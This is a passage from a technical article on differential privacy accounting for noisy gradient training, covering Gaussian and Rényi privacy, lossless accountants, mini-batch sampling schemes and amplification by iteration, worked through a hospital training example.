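This is the guarantee of Gaussian differential privacy (GDP) with parameter μ. The squares of the parameters add under composition, so steps with parameters μ₁, μ₂, … have a total parameter of √(μ₁² + μ₂² + …).

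Putting the run's total ρ into the earlier formula for the smallest δ of one Gaussian step gives the exact curve.

At ρ = 0.1 and ε = 1.99, the exact formula for Gaussian noise gives δ ≈ 10⁻⁶. Finding ε for a given δ requires a numerical search, which a computer finishes almost instantly.

GDP also describes an attack more accurately than one (ε, δ) pair does. If an attacker accepts a 10 per cent chance of wrongly declaring that a patient's record was used, 0.447-GDP limits their chance of detecting a record that was used to 20 per cent. The limit from the pair (1.99, 10⁻⁶) alone is 73 per cent. If the attacker accepts only a 1 per cent chance of a false positive, the limits are 3.0 per cent under GDP and 7.3 per cent under the pair.

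The value μ = √(2ρ) depends on the noise. For an algorithm known only to satisfy ρ-zCDP, Chen, Pandey and Awan proved in November 2026 that the smallest guaranteed parameter is

μ = 2Φ⁻¹(1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)), where t solves t · tanh(t/2) = ρ,

and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard Gaussian's cumulative distribution function. At ρ = 0.1 this gives μ = 0.563 instead of 0.447. Their proof reduces any successful attack to a yes-or-no test and shows that a test good enough to violate μ-GDP would also violate ρ-zCDP at some order. Reading ε off the 0.563 curve gives 2.57 at δ = 10⁻⁶, which is worse than the 2.14 from converting ρ directly. An analyst who has only ρ and needs an (ε, δ) pair should therefore not go through GDP.

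Converting to GDP before composing is more useful for a run with mostly Gaussian steps and a few others. If the hospital used the exponential mechanism with ε = 0.1 to choose a checkpoint on its training patients, ρ would rise from 0.1 to 0.10125, and the sharper conversion would give ε = 2.16. Chen, Pandey and Awan found the exact GDP parameter for bounded-range algorithms such as the exponential mechanism, 2Φ⁻¹(1/(1 + e^(−ε/2))), which is 0.063 here. Composing this step with the gradient steps gives μ = √(0.447² + 0.063²) = 0.452 and ε = 2.02. They also proved that converting each zCDP release to GDP first always gives a smaller total μ than adding the ρ values and then converting.

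### Rényi differential privacy

Rényi differential privacy (RDP) keeps a separate bound on the divergence at each order α and adds these bounds over the steps, one order at a time. In the standard conversion, a bound r at order α implies

ε = r + log(1/δ)/(α − 1).

For full-batch Gaussian steps, the RDP bound at order α is ρα, the same as in zCDP, so the two methods give identical results. Minimising over α gives the standard formula again, and the best order for the hospital is 12.75. At order 2, the same run gets ε = 14.0. Software usually checks a list of orders, and here order 12 gives ε = 2.46 and order 13 gives 2.45. RDP has an advantage when the divergence is not linear in α, as with random mini-batches.

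Riess, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal conversion from Rényi Differential Privacy to f-Differential Privacy*, found the tightest limits on attacks that follow from a full set of Rényi bounds. They describe an attack by its two error rates, the chance of a false alarm and the chance of a miss. Each Rényi bound rules out some combinations of the two, because turning the output into a yes-or-no decision is post-processing and cannot raise the divergence. The combinations allowed at every order form a region whose lower edge is the guarantee. For each point on that edge, they construct a randomised-response algorithm that meets all the Rényi bounds and has exactly those error rates, so no better conversion exists.

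The usual definitions ignore the Rényi orders between ½ and 1, which makes the conversion from zCDP to (ε, δ) strictly weaker. Even the best conversion is loose for Gaussian noise, because the randomised-response algorithms also satisfy the Rényi bounds. Recovering the exact curve requires analysing the noise itself.

### Accountants that track the whole loss distribution

Numerical accountants avoid conversion losses by storing the distribution of the privacy loss instead of a bound on its moments. They rest on a simple fact that Steinke proves for independent releases: the total loss is a sum of independent losses, so its distribution is the convolution of the individual ones. A typical calculation for a training run has four stages:

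1. Find two output distributions for one step that are at least as easy to tell apart as those from any pair of neighbouring datasets. Researchers call them a dominating pair. They must cover every value of the earlier outputs, which makes the method valid for adaptive runs.
2. Compute the distribution of the privacy loss for this pair on a fine grid, rounding losses upwards so that the final guarantee stays valid.
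3. Convolve it with itself once per step, usually with a fast Fourier transform.
4. Compute δ for each ε as the average of max{0, 1 − exp(ε − Z)}, the true charge from the sharper conversion.

For the hospital's gradients, the dominating pair is N(0, 1) and N(0.0141, 1). The loss of each step is Gaussian, and the sum over 1,000 steps is N(0.1, 0.2). The accountant returns ε = 1.99 up to rounding, which does not improve on the formula. The numerical method is useful when the loss has no convenient form, for example with Laplace noise or random mini-batches.

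Bok (2026), in *Can Rényi Accountants Beat Lossless Accountants for DP-SGD?*, calls these methods "lossless accountants". They have several names, including privacy loss distributions, privacy loss random variables and f-DP, but are mathematically equivalent. Widely used libraries such as Opacus and JAX-Privacy offer both lossless and Rényi accountants. A lossless accountant is never worse than a Rényi accountant that starts from the same dominating pair, but Bok found settings with fixed-size random batches where a Rényi accountant can use a more favourable pair and do better.

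### Reporting μ instead of ε

Because the Gaussian curve is exact, some researchers propose changing what papers report. Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, argue that a single (ε, δ) pair leaves out too much. Values of ε computed at different δ are not comparable. They point out that a realistic algorithm with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ can be more private in every respect than one with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

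They propose computing the full curve with a numerical accountant and then reporting the smallest μ whose Gaussian curve is a valid bound. To test the fit, they measure "regret", roughly how far the reported curve lies from the true one. The table gives their figures for Laplace noise and for an image classifier trained with DP-SGD, with δ = 10⁻⁵ where a single δ is needed:

| Reported guarantee | Regret, Laplace noise | Regret, image classifier |
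|---|---|---|
| (ε, δ) | 3.42% | 21.70% |
| ρ-zCDP | 4.83% | 21.80% |
| RDP at all orders | 3.38% | 20.80% |
| μ-GDP | 3.70% | 0.10% |

The classifier's actual guarantee lets an attacker with a 10 per cent false-alarm rate detect at most 61 per cent of training records. The (ε, δ) pair would allow 99.95 per cent. The advantage of μ depends on the privacy loss being close to Gaussian, which tends to happen over many small noisy steps. For a single Laplace release, μ gives a slightly weaker bound than the pair.

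The large regret for zCDP applies when the reader knows only ρ. For the hospital, "ρ = 0.1 with Gaussian noise" and "μ = 0.447" contain the same information, because either number determines the other.

People have more experience with ε than with μ, so a reader may not know whether μ = 0.447 is large. Kulynych and Honkela (2026), in *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy*, matched the two scales by the success of the strongest membership inference attack, which tries to decide whether a given record was in the data. They recommend μ ≈ ε/5 as a cautious conversion from a pure ε, and μ ≈ ε/3 where rare events can be ignored. By these rules, the hospital's run is comparable to a pure ε between 1.3 and 2.2. The conversion gives a range because GDP has no single worst-case ratio of detections to false alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, an attacker on the hospital's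 model detects a used record at most 4.1 times as often as they raise a false alarm. At 1 in 100,000 the ratio is 6.7, and it keeps rising as false alarms become rarer.

### Where zCDP is still the better tool

For the final (ε, δ) statement of a run with Gaussian noise, the exact formula gives a tighter guarantee than any conversion from ρ alone. For designing an algorithm, zCDP is usually more convenient. The equation σ² = 2TL²/(n²ρ) gives the noise variance for any number of steps, so we can substitute it into an accuracy proof and then choose the best T. A numerical accountant would have to search for σ again for every T and would not produce a formula to use in the proof.

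Theoretical papers don't always take this route. In their 2025 work on faster private optimisation, Marchis and Loh guarantee privacy with Gaussian noise and advanced composition. They state their error rates up to logarithmic factors, so the choice makes little difference to those rates. Using such an analysis to set the noise of a real system would incur the factor of about 8 found above.

Different people or programs can also share a budget in ρ. An analyst who knows that 0.03 remains can use it for gradients, noisy loss reports or a private choice of step size without knowing what noise earlier releases used. Lossless accounting requires the loss distribution of every release. RDP has the same flexibility as zCDP, and Riess and colleagues list techniques that depend on it, including tracking a separate privacy loss for each person and accounting for the choice of training settings. They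 also note that zCDP is the usual tool when a pipeline combines Gaussian noise with the exponential mechanism.

These uses are compatible with the exact formula as long as the run's record includes the ρ and noise type of every release. The hospital can plan with ρ = 0.1 and, if every release is Gaussian, state ε = 1.99 at the end. If some releases are not Gaussian, it can convert those to GDP individually or use the total ρ to report an ε of 2.14 or a little more.

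## Random mini-batches and why zCDP misses their benefit

Full-batch training needs every record's gradient at every step, which takes a lot of computation. DP-SGD instead computes each step's gradient on a small random batch, and a record outside the batch has no effect on that step. ρ does not fall, even though this sampling should make the run more private.

Suppose the hospital now trains for 1,000 steps on random batches of about 100 from its 10,000 records. At each step it clips each patient's gradient to length 1 and adds noise with standard deviation 1 to the sum, so the noise multiplier is 1. Under add/remove neighbours, the usual choice in analyses of random batches, one patient's record changes the sum by at most 1. This gives ρ = ½ per step and ρ = 500 for the run. At δ = 10⁻⁶ the standard conversion gives ε = 666, which is too large to give meaningful protection. Accounting for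 the random batches lowers ε to about 2.1.

### Why a secret random batch helps

The simplest scheme is Poisson sampling, in which each record joins each batch independently with probability q, here 0.01. Let P be the distribution of a step's output when the patient's record is in the batch, and Q the distribution when it isn't. If the hospital holds the record, the output comes from P with probability q and from Q with probability 1 − q. If the hospital doesn't hold it, the output always comes from Q. The attacker therefore has to distinguish Q from a mixture that is 99 per cent Q.

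For (ε, δ)-differential privacy the gain takes one line to prove. If P(S) ≤ e^ε Q(S) + δ for every set S of outputs, then

(1 − q)Q(S) + qP(S) ≤ (1 + q(e^ε − 1)) · Q(S) + qδ.

The sampled step therefore has ε′ = log(1 + q(e^ε − 1)) and δ′ = qδ, and the other direction is similar. For example, sampling reduces ε = 1 to ε′ = 0.017. Researchers call this privacy amplification by sampling. *Subsampled Rényi Differential Privacy and Analytical Moments Accountant* (Wang, Balle and Kasiviswanathan, 2018) gives the same formula for fixed-size batches when neighbouring datasets differ by replacing one record.

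All of this depends on the attacker not knowing who was in each batch. If a training log with the batch lists leaks, each step that used the patient's record adds the full ρ = ½ to that patient's total. A record is used about ten times on average in 1,000 steps, but about one patient in 300 has their record used at least 20 times.

### The proof that ρ does not improve

Let r(y) = P(y)/Q(y) be the likelihood ratio of an output y when the record is certainly in the batch. With sampling, the ratio becomes 1 − q + q·r(y), and the Rényi divergence D_α of the sampled step satisfies

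exp((α − 1)D_α) = E[(1 − q + q·r(y))^α], with y drawn from Q.

Dropping the term 1 − q can only lower the right-hand side, so it is at least q^α · E[r(y)^α]. For Gaussian noise the unsampled divergence is exactly ρα, which makes E[r(y)^α] equal to exp((α − 1)ρα). Taking logarithms and dividing by α − 1 gives

D_α ≥ ρα − (α/(α − 1)) · log(1/q).

A zCDP guarantee needs one constant that is at least D_α/α at every order α. Dividing the bound by α gives ρ − log(1/q)/(α − 1), which approaches ρ as α grows, so no constant below ρ works, however small q is. In the hospital's case, D_α/α is already at least 0.495 at order 1,000, and it would be at least 0.486 even if each record joined only one batch in a million. Sampling cannot raise the constant either, because mixing in Q never increases the divergence from Q, so the smallest valid constant is exactly ρ. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2019) use this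 argument in *Differentially Private Model Publishing for Deep Learning* to explain why zCDP cannot describe the benefit of sampling.

The problem appears in the privacy loss of single outputs. Let y be the component of the noisy sum along the patient's gradient, after subtracting everyone else's contribution. Then y is centred at 1 when the batch includes the patient's record and at 0 otherwise.

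| Output y | Loss if the record is certainly in the batch | Loss with 1 per cent sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.006 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 0.28 |
| 8 | 7.5 | 2.95 |
| 12 | 11.5 | 6.90 |

Sampling divides the loss by nearly 100 for ordinary outputs, but only subtracts log 100 ≈ 4.6 from it for extreme ones, because an output of 12 is such strong evidence that the attacker no longer doubts that the record was in the batch. The change happens near y = 5.1, where r(y) = 1/q. The hospital's steps produce an output beyond that point about four times in ten million, but the Rényi divergence at high orders depends almost entirely on such outputs, and zCDP requires its bound to hold at every order.

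zCDP misses the benefit of sampling because the privacy loss of Gaussian noise has no upper limit. If a step satisfies ε-differential privacy with δ = 0, the amplification formula applies directly and sampling makes ρ much smaller. With ε = 1 and q = 0.01, the worst-case ρ falls from 0.462 to about 0.00015. But noisy gradients with thousands of coordinates need Gaussian noise, so this is little help in training.

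### Disjoint batches

zCDP does give credit when each record appears in only one batch per epoch, meaning one pass through the data. Suppose the hospital splits its records into 100 fixed batches of 100 and goes through them in order. Yu and colleagues prove that if the steps on disjoint batches have parameters ρ₁, …, ρ_k, the whole epoch satisfies zCDP with the largest of them, where ordinary composition would give the sum.

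The reason, as with separate training and validation patients, is that each record is used in only one of the releases. For a patient in batch 37, the first 36 steps don't use the record, step 37 satisfies ρ₃₇-zCDP, and the later steps are only post-processing. Adding a record must not change the batches of the others, so the new record could, for example, fill an empty place.

With noise multiplier 1, each epoch adds 0.5 to ρ. The 1,000 steps make up 10 epochs, so the run has ρ = 5, a hundredth of the sum over all steps. The standard conversion gives ε = 21.6, and the exact Gaussian formula gives 19.4.

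Yu and colleagues stated the rule with the average of the ρᵢ in the conference version of their paper and later replaced the average with the maximum. The two are equal when every batch has the same noise. But if ρᵢ is 0.5 for half the batches and 0.1 for the other half, the average is 0.3, while a patient in one of the less noisy batches has a privacy loss of 0.5. Assigning patients to batches at random doesn't make the average correct, for the same reason that sampling doesn't lower ρ: at high orders, the divergence comes from the runs in which the patient landed in a less noisy batch. Yu and colleagues kept the noise constant within each epoch of their experiments, so the error did not affect their results.

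### Truncated CDP

The problem arises only at high orders, so one fix is to drop the requirement there. *Composable and Versatile Privacy via Truncated CDP* (Bun, Dwork and colleagues, 2018) defines (ρ, ω)-tCDP, which requires D_α ≤ ρα only for orders α between 1 and a limit ω. Setting ω to infinity gives zCDP. With a finite ω, the privacy loss has Gaussian-like tails up to some distance and heavier, exponential tails beyond it. Under composition, the ρ values add and the smallest ω applies to the whole run. The conversion to (ε, δ) is the standard zCDP formula as long as log(1/δ) ≤ (ω − 1)²ρ. For smaller δ, it is ε = ρω + log(1/δ)/(ω − 1).

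Unlike zCDP, truncated CDP (tCDP) improves with sampling. For fixed-size batches and neighbouring datasets that differ by replacing one record, Bun and colleagues prove that a ρ-zCDP step on a random fraction q of the data satisfies tCDP with parameters 13q²ρ and log(1/q)/(4ρ). The theorem needs ρ ≤ 0.1, q ≤ 0.1 and a mild condition relating them, so it doesn't cover a noise multiplier of 1.

The tCDP sampling bound covers a noise multiplier of 5. Replacing a record changes the sum of clipped gradients by at most 2, so a step has ρ = 2²/(2 × 5²) = 0.08. Without sampling, 1,000 steps add up to ρ = 80, or ε = 146 at δ = 10⁻⁶. With sampling, each step has ρ = 13 × 0.0001 × 0.08 = 0.000104, and the run satisfies tCDP with ρ = 0.104 and ω = 14.4, which gives ε = 2.50 at the same δ.

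The factor q² is the best possible. Noise with standard deviation 5 on the sum of 100 gradients has standard deviation 0.05 on their average. Full-batch training with that much noise on the average gradient would have ρ = 0.008 over 1,000 steps, which is exactly q² times 80. Sampling can at most reduce ρ to this full-batch value, with a hundredth of the gradient computations. Offsetting the constant 13 takes about 3.6 times the noise. Bun and colleagues show that the constant cannot go below 1 and that the limit ω cannot grow faster than log(1/q)/ρ.

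For theory the constant matters little. Kulkarni, Lee and Liu (2021), in *Private Non-smooth Empirical Risk Minimization and Stochastic Convex Optimization in Subquadratic Steps*, apply truncated CDP to noisy mini-batch gradients of L-Lipschitz losses. For T steps with batches of size B, they find that noise on the summed gradient with standard deviation

c · L · B · √(T log(1/δ)) / (εn)

is enough for (ε, δ)-differential privacy, where c is a constant, provided B ≤ n/10 and ε is at most a constant times B²T/n². Dividing by B gives the noise on the average gradient, and B drops out. Up to the constant, this is the noise that full-batch training needs. Kulkarni and colleagues use the saving to reach the best possible error with about n^(3/2)/d^(1/8) + n²/d gradient computations. Ignoring constants and the dependence on ε and δ, that is about 330,000 for the hospital's n and d, where the 2014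 algorithm of Bassily and colleagues would need 100 million.

### The moments accountant and sampled RDP

Practitioners care about the constant, so they compute the sampled divergence at each order instead of bounding it by a line. For a whole-number order α, expanding the power in E[(1 − q + q·r)^α] and using the Gaussian value of E[r^k] gives

exp((α − 1)D_α) = Σₖ (α choose k) · (1 − q)^(α−k) · q^k · exp(k(k − 1)/(2σ²)),

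where k runs from 0 to α and σ is the noise multiplier. Adding these values over the steps and converting the totals works as it does for any Rényi guarantee. This is in essence the moments accountant of Abadi and colleagues, which checks a fixed list of orders. Wang and colleagues replace the list with a search over all orders.

For the hospital's batches of 100 with noise multiplier 1, the formula gives:

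| Order α | D_α of one step, record certainly in the batch | D_α of one step, sampled | Total over 1,000 steps | ε at δ = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.00017 | 0.17 | 14.0 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.00036 | 0.36 | 4.97 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.00058 | 0.58 | 3.35 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.00089 | 0.89 | 2.87 |
| 9 | 4.5 | 0.0018 | 1.78 | 3.51 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.038 | 38.3 | 39.8 |
| 20 | 10 | 5.15 | 5,150 | 5,150 |

Up to order 8, sampling divides the divergence by several thousand. This reduction shrinks sharply between orders 9 and 10, and by order 20 the sampled step has about half the divergence of the unsampled one. The lower bound from the proof predicts this change near α = 9.2, where ρα overtakes log(1/q). In an example by Yu and colleagues with the same q and a noise multiplier of 4, the divergence stays close to zero until order 147 and then climbs at the unsampled rate. Wang and colleagues found a similar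 turning point for fixed-size batches with any type of noise. With Laplace noise, whose privacy loss is bounded, the divergence levels off at a value proportional to q.

The best order here is 8, which gives ε = 2.87. The sharper conversion lowers ε to 2.44. A lossless accountant, which tracks the full distribution of the privacy loss, gives about 2.1 by comparing N(0, 1) with the mixture of 99 per cent N(0, 1) and 1 per cent N(1, 1).

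In the example from Abadi and colleagues where the moments accountant gave ε = 1.26 and advanced composition gave 9.34, both figures account for sampling. The noise multiplier was 4, so adding up zCDP over the 10,000 steps without accounting for sampling gives ρ = 312.5, which converts to an ε of about 432. Although zCDP gives a much smaller ε than advanced composition when every step uses all the data, it gives a much larger one here.

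Sampling is not free even with good accounting. The next table keeps the noise on the average gradient at 0.01 for 1,000 steps and changes only the batch size, using the standard conversion throughout:

| Expected batch size | Noise multiplier | Gradients computed | ε at δ = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100,000 | 2.87 |
| 500 | 5 | 500,000 | 1.76 |
| 10,000 (all records) | 100 | 10,000,000 | 1.71 |

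Training with a batch of 500 takes a twentieth of the computation of full-batch training and gives almost the same ε. With a batch of 100, the noise multiplier is small enough for single outputs to be revealing, and ε rises by two thirds.

### The sampling scheme is part of the guarantee

All the figures in the last two tables assume Poisson sampling, where batch sizes vary. The hospital's batches would have 100 records on average with a standard deviation of about 10, which is awkward for hardware that works best with equal batches. Developers therefore often form batches in other ways:

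| Scheme | How batches form | Batch size | Times a record takes part in 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | Each record joins each batch independently with probability 0.01 | Varies | 10 on average |
| Fixed size | Each step draws 100 different records afresh | 100 | 10 on average |
| Shuffling | Each epoch reorders the data and cuts it into 100 blocks | 100 | Exactly 10 |
| Random allocation | Each record gets a fixed number of steps, chosen at random separately from other records | Varies | Exactly 10 |

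Yu and colleagues illustrate the difference with the numbers 0 to 9. With a batch size of 1, two TensorFlow batching functions returned every number exactly once in ten steps. True random sampling with probability 0.1 returned 7 four times, never returned 0, 6 or 8, and left three of the ten batches empty.

They also found several public DP-SGD implementations that shuffled the data but reported the moments accountant's figure for random sampling, which understates the privacy loss. The practice has continued. In *Trade-off Functions for DP-SGD with Subsampling based on Random Allocation*, van Dijk and Ertan (2026) write that Poisson sampling is uncommon in practice, and that deployed implementations shuffle while the analyses assume Poisson batches. They cite lower bounds by Chua and colleagues that show substantial privacy loss from shuffled training when the noise is small.

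If the hospital shuffles, it can always use the disjoint-batch rule, which gives ε = 19.4 at noise multiplier 1. The true value for shuffling may be well below 19.4, but reporting 2.1 would still be wrong. Shuffling and Poisson sampling differ most when there is little noise. A shuffled record takes part in every epoch, so an attacker always has something to find, whereas a Poisson-sampled record has a 37 per cent chance of missing any given epoch.

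The guarantee also depends on the neighbouring relation. Fixed-size batches go naturally with replace neighbours, under which one record can change the sum by 2C instead of C. At noise multiplier 1, an unsampled step then has ρ = 2 instead of 0.5. Two papers that both report "noise multiplier 1, 1 per cent sampling" may therefore have quite different guarantees.

Batches drawn by Poisson sampling can stop being Poisson samples later in the algorithm. Some methods compute a noisy update, test whether it seems to help, and discard it if it doesn't. *Revisiting Privacy Amplification by Subsampling in Selective Release DPSGD* (Huang, 2026) shows that a record which makes acceptance more likely appears in accepted batches with probability greater than the sampling rate q, which an earlier method had kept using. By Bayes' rule, the correct probability is q times the ratio of the acceptance probability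 with the record in the batch to the overall acceptance probability. Suppose a record can move the test score by half a standard deviation of the test's noise, and the threshold is at most one standard deviation away. Huang's bound on the ratio is then 1.94. Since privacy loss grows roughly with q², the actual loss could be almost four times what the method reported.

### Fixed-size batches, where a Rényi accountant can win

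Bok found a Rényi accountant outperforming a lossless one in settings with fixed-size batches and replace neighbours. In those settings, the two accountants can start from different pairs of worst-case distributions.

We compare the patient's record with whichever record would otherwise have filled its place in the batch. In units of the noise, the patient's gradient shifts the sum by a vector a, and the replacement's gradient shifts it by a vector b. Clipping keeps a, b and a − b no longer than 2/σ. On both datasets the step's output is a mixture, usually centred at 0, but with probability q centred at a on the dataset with the patient's record and at b on the other.

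Lossless accounting requires a single pair of distributions that is worst for every ε, including negative ones. The worst case has b = 0 for positive ε and a = 0 for negative ε. No single choice of a and b is worst for both, so the accountant must combine the two cases into an artificial pair that is at least as bad as each. It then uses this pessimistic pair at every step of the run.

A Rényi accountant needs only the worst case at one order α at a time. Bok proved that this occurs when a, b and 0 form an isosceles triangle in a plane, with a and a − b both at the full length 2/σ. The accountant then only has to search over one number, which sets the shape of the triangle. It still loses some tightness when it converts to (ε, δ), so it gives the smaller ε only when its loss is less than the other accountant's. In Bok's numerical comparisons, it did so in a range of settings but not in all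 of them. Both values of ε are valid upper bounds, so a developer can compute both and report the smaller. In every case it covers, Bok's asymptotic analysis also shows that the new bound improves on earlier Rényi bounds for this scheme, including the one by Wang and colleagues.

### Random allocation

Dong and Özgür (2026) argue in *Less Random, More Private* that the most random scheme is not the most private. Among schemes in which each record draws its steps independently of the other records, with the same expected number of steps, they find that fixing the number exactly is most private both when the noise is very small and when it is very large. For the hospital, each record would take part in exactly 10 of the 1,000 steps, with every set of 10 equally likely.

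For very small noise, the privacy loss of a record that took part in m steps is approximately

m/(2σ²) + (a Gaussian term of order 1/σ) + log(probability of that particular set of steps).

Under Poisson sampling, the number of steps m that include a patient's record varies, and patients with a high m dominate the tail of the loss. At a noise multiplier of 0.25, each participation adds 8 to the loss. Leaving out the Gaussian term, a record that takes part 10 times has a loss of roughly 80 − 56 = 24, while one that takes part 20 times has a loss of roughly 160 − 102 = 58. If every record took part in exactly 10 steps, the loss would be about 80 − 54 = 26. Poisson sampling spreads probability over more possible sets of steps, which lowers the typical loss by only 2 but makes the tail much longer.

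The same formula shows why the 10 steps should be allowed to fall anywhere among the 1,000. Requiring one step in each of 10 epochs leaves 10²⁰ possible sets, compared with 2.6 × 10²³ without that restriction. Each set is therefore more likely, and the loss is about 8 higher.

These limits describe runs with very little or very much noise, and real training lies in between. For that middle range, Dong and Özgür estimate δ by simulation, drawing outputs and computing the likelihood ratio of each. Summing over all possible sets of steps would take too long, but a recursive calculation needs only about 10 × 1,000 operations per output, and a bound that is faster to compute lets the program skip most outputs. Because a simulated δ is only an estimate, they use a verification procedure that counts the chance of a wrong estimate as part of δ. Across more than 60 training configurations, random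 allocation needed up to 9.6 per cent less noise than Poisson sampling in the low-noise settings, and the two matched when the noise was large. This modest gain requires no extra computation.

van Dijk and Ertan studied the version with one step per epoch and found formulas that a developer can evaluate by hand. In an epoch of M batches, the attacker sees M noisy numbers. If the record is absent they are all pure noise, and if it is present, one of them, at an unknown place, has 1/σ added. The largest of M pure-noise values is typically near √(2 ln M). When 1/σ is bigger than that, the shifted value tends to stand out and sampling hides nothing. This matches the threshold from an earlier result by the same two researchers, that no meaningful guarantee exists for σ < 1/√(2 ln M), whether the batches come from shuffling or random allocation. With the hospital's 100 batches per epoch, the threshold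 is 0.33.

Their new bound requires σ of at least √(3/ln M), which is 0.81 for the hospital, and much more data than the hospital has. With σ = 1 and a single epoch, limiting the attacker's advantage over random guessing to 0.01 takes about 1.14 million batches and 11.4 million records. The bound is about 20 times looser in this case than the numerically exact value, so a numerical accountant would certify the same guarantee for far smaller datasets. Over E epochs, the explicit bound on the attacker's advantage grows in proportion to E. van Dijk and Ertan prove that for large M the true growth is closer to √E, as with Poisson sampling, but they leave open how large M has to be.

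## When only the final model is released

The hospital's ρ of 0.1 covers an attacker who sees all 1,000 noisy gradients. If the hospital publishes only the last model and keeps the gradients and earlier models secret, the attacker sees much less, so the true ρ may be smaller, by an amount that depends on the loss. For a convex loss with the hospital's settings, the known theorems give no improvement. With a strong penalty on large parameters, ε falls from 1.99 to 0.83. There is no useful general theorem for neural networks, and attacks on trained networks suggest that in the worst case this secrecy adds little privacy.

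### How later noise can hide an early difference

Secrecy sometimes does nothing at all. With a linear loss and no projection, the final model is θ₀ minus η times the sum of the noisy gradients. One patient can shift that sum by TΔ, and the noise in it has variance Tσ² per coordinate, so the final model alone has

ρ = (TΔ)²/(2Tσ²) = TΔ²/(2σ²).

This equals the sum over steps. The final model gives away as much as all 1,000 gradients together.

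Hiding the intermediate models helps more when each record is used only once. In the earlier example of 100 fixed batches with noise multiplier 1, one pass through the data has ρ = 0.5 if the attacker sees every step. If a patient's record is in batch 37, steps 38 to 100 don't use it, but each adds fresh noise to the parameters. In the final model, the patient's contribution is therefore masked by 64 draws of noise instead of one, and the argument below lowers this patient's ρ to 0.5/64 ≈ 0.008 for an attacker who sees only that model. A patient in the last batch gets no later noise and keeps the full 0.5. The guarantee has to cover everyone, so the overall ρ for fixed batches stays at 0.5.

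The argument works only if the later updates are contractive, meaning that they never increase the distance between two points. Otherwise, an early difference between two runs could grow faster than the noise. Gradient steps on a smooth convex loss are contractive if the step size is small enough. In one dimension, a gradient step maps θ to θ − ηℓ′(θ), which has slope 1 − ηℓ″(θ). Convexity makes ℓ″ at least 0. If the loss is also β-smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance, ℓ″ is at most β. With η ≤ 2/β, the slope lies between −1 and 1, so the step is contractive. The same holds in higher dimensions, and projection onto a convex set is also contractive.

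### Trading distance for noise

Feldman and colleagues turned this idea into a proof in 2018 and called it privacy amplification by iteration. They used a shifted Rényi divergence, which ignores differences up to a distance z. Formally, D_α^(z)(P‖Q) is the smallest Rényi divergence from Q of any distribution that we can make from P by moving every outcome by at most z. Two rules describe how it changes during a training step:

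- **Noise.** After both runs receive Gaussian noise with standard deviation ησ per coordinate, the divergence at shift z is at most the earlier divergence at shift z + a, plus αa²/(2η²σ²). This holds for any a ≥ 0.
- **Contraction.** If both updates are contractive and differ by at most s at every θ, the divergence at shift z + s after the update is at most the divergence at shift z before it.

The proof starts from the final model with a shift of zero and applies the rules backwards, one step at a time. At step t the noise rule raises the shift by some amount aₜ, at a price, and the contraction rule then lowers it by sₜ, the most by which the two datasets' updates can differ at that step. At the start of training both runs are at the same θ₀, so nothing remains to pay. The final model therefore satisfies zCDP with

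ρ = (a₁² + … + a_T²)/(2η²σ²).

We may choose any aₜ, provided that a₁ + … + aₜ never exceeds s₁ + … + sₜ and the two totals are equal at the end. Only noise from the step that creates a difference, or from later steps, can hide it.

Because ρ depends on the squares of the aₜ, spreading a difference over more steps lowers it. For the patient in batch 37, spreading one difference over 64 steps divides ρ by 64. In full-batch training, every step creates a new difference of up to ηΔ. The smallest ρ then comes from setting aₜ = ηΔ at every step, which gives TΔ²/(2σ²) again, so the 2018 argument doesn't lower the hospital's ρ.

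### Convex losses on a bounded set

In 2022, *Privacy of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent* showed that projection can stop the growth of ρ. If the parameters always stay in a set of diameter D, two runs can never be further than D apart, whatever happened earlier. The theorem has these conditions:

- Every record's loss is convex, L-Lipschitz and β-smooth.
- The permitted set is convex with diameter D, and each step projects onto it.
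- The step size η is at most 2/β.
- The run starts from a fixed point in the set, and only the last model is released.

Up to a constant factor, full-batch training then satisfies zCDP with

ρ ≈ (L²/(n²σ²)) · min{T, Dn/(Lη)}.

The first term in the minimum is the usual sum. The second doesn't depend on T, so the privacy loss stops growing after about Dn/(Lη) steps. One record moves the two runs apart by order ηL/n per step, so they need roughly that many steps to reach opposite ends of the set.

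For random mini-batches, the same formula holds as a Rényi bound, but only up to a limited order α and only if σ is above 8√2·L/b, where b is the batch size. This is a noise multiplier of about 11. Numerical versions of the bound work for smaller noise. For batches in a fixed order, the formula has an extra term of order L²/(b²σ²), which accounts for the privacy loss of people whose data is in the last batches.

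The proof goes back only R steps from the end. At that point it uses nothing about the history except that the two models are within D of each other, and it spreads this distance over the last R steps along with the new differences. For full-batch training the cost is

ρ = R(D/R + ηΔ)²/(2η²σ²).

A larger R reduces the privacy loss from the old distance but adds loss from more gradients. The total is smallest at R = D/(ηΔ), which gives ρ = 2DΔ/(ησ²).

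With D = 1 and η = 0.1, the hospital's threshold Dn/(Lη) is 100,000 steps, a hundred times the length of its run. With explicit constants, the new bound levels off at ρ = 20, which the ordinary sum reaches only after 200,000 steps. That ρ corresponds to an ε near 49, which gives no meaningful protection, so the hospital gains nothing from this theorem.

Larger steps would lower the plateau, but not usefully. The logistic loss is ¼-smooth when feature vectors have length at most 1, so η could be as large as 8. The plateau would then be ρ = 0.25, still above the hospital's 0.1, and the noise in each step would typically have length 11 in a set only 1 across.

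A better proof could improve the result by only a constant factor in general. *Privacy of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent* shows this with two datasets in which every loss is zero except one record's, which is linear. Training on one dataset is a random walk in an interval, and training on the other adds a slight drift. After enough steps, the drift shows in the final position. The gap between the proved upper and lower bounds is still wide, with an unoptimised constant of 10⁻⁷ in the lower bound.

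Some common changes to training remove this benefit. If the step size shrinks like t^(−c), with c between 0 and 1, the bound keeps growing like T^c. The theorem covers the last model but not an average of the models along the way, and when batches are used in a fixed order, the average is provably less private. It is an open question whether similar bounds hold for optimisers that adapt their step sizes to past gradients, such as Adam.

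### Strongly convex losses

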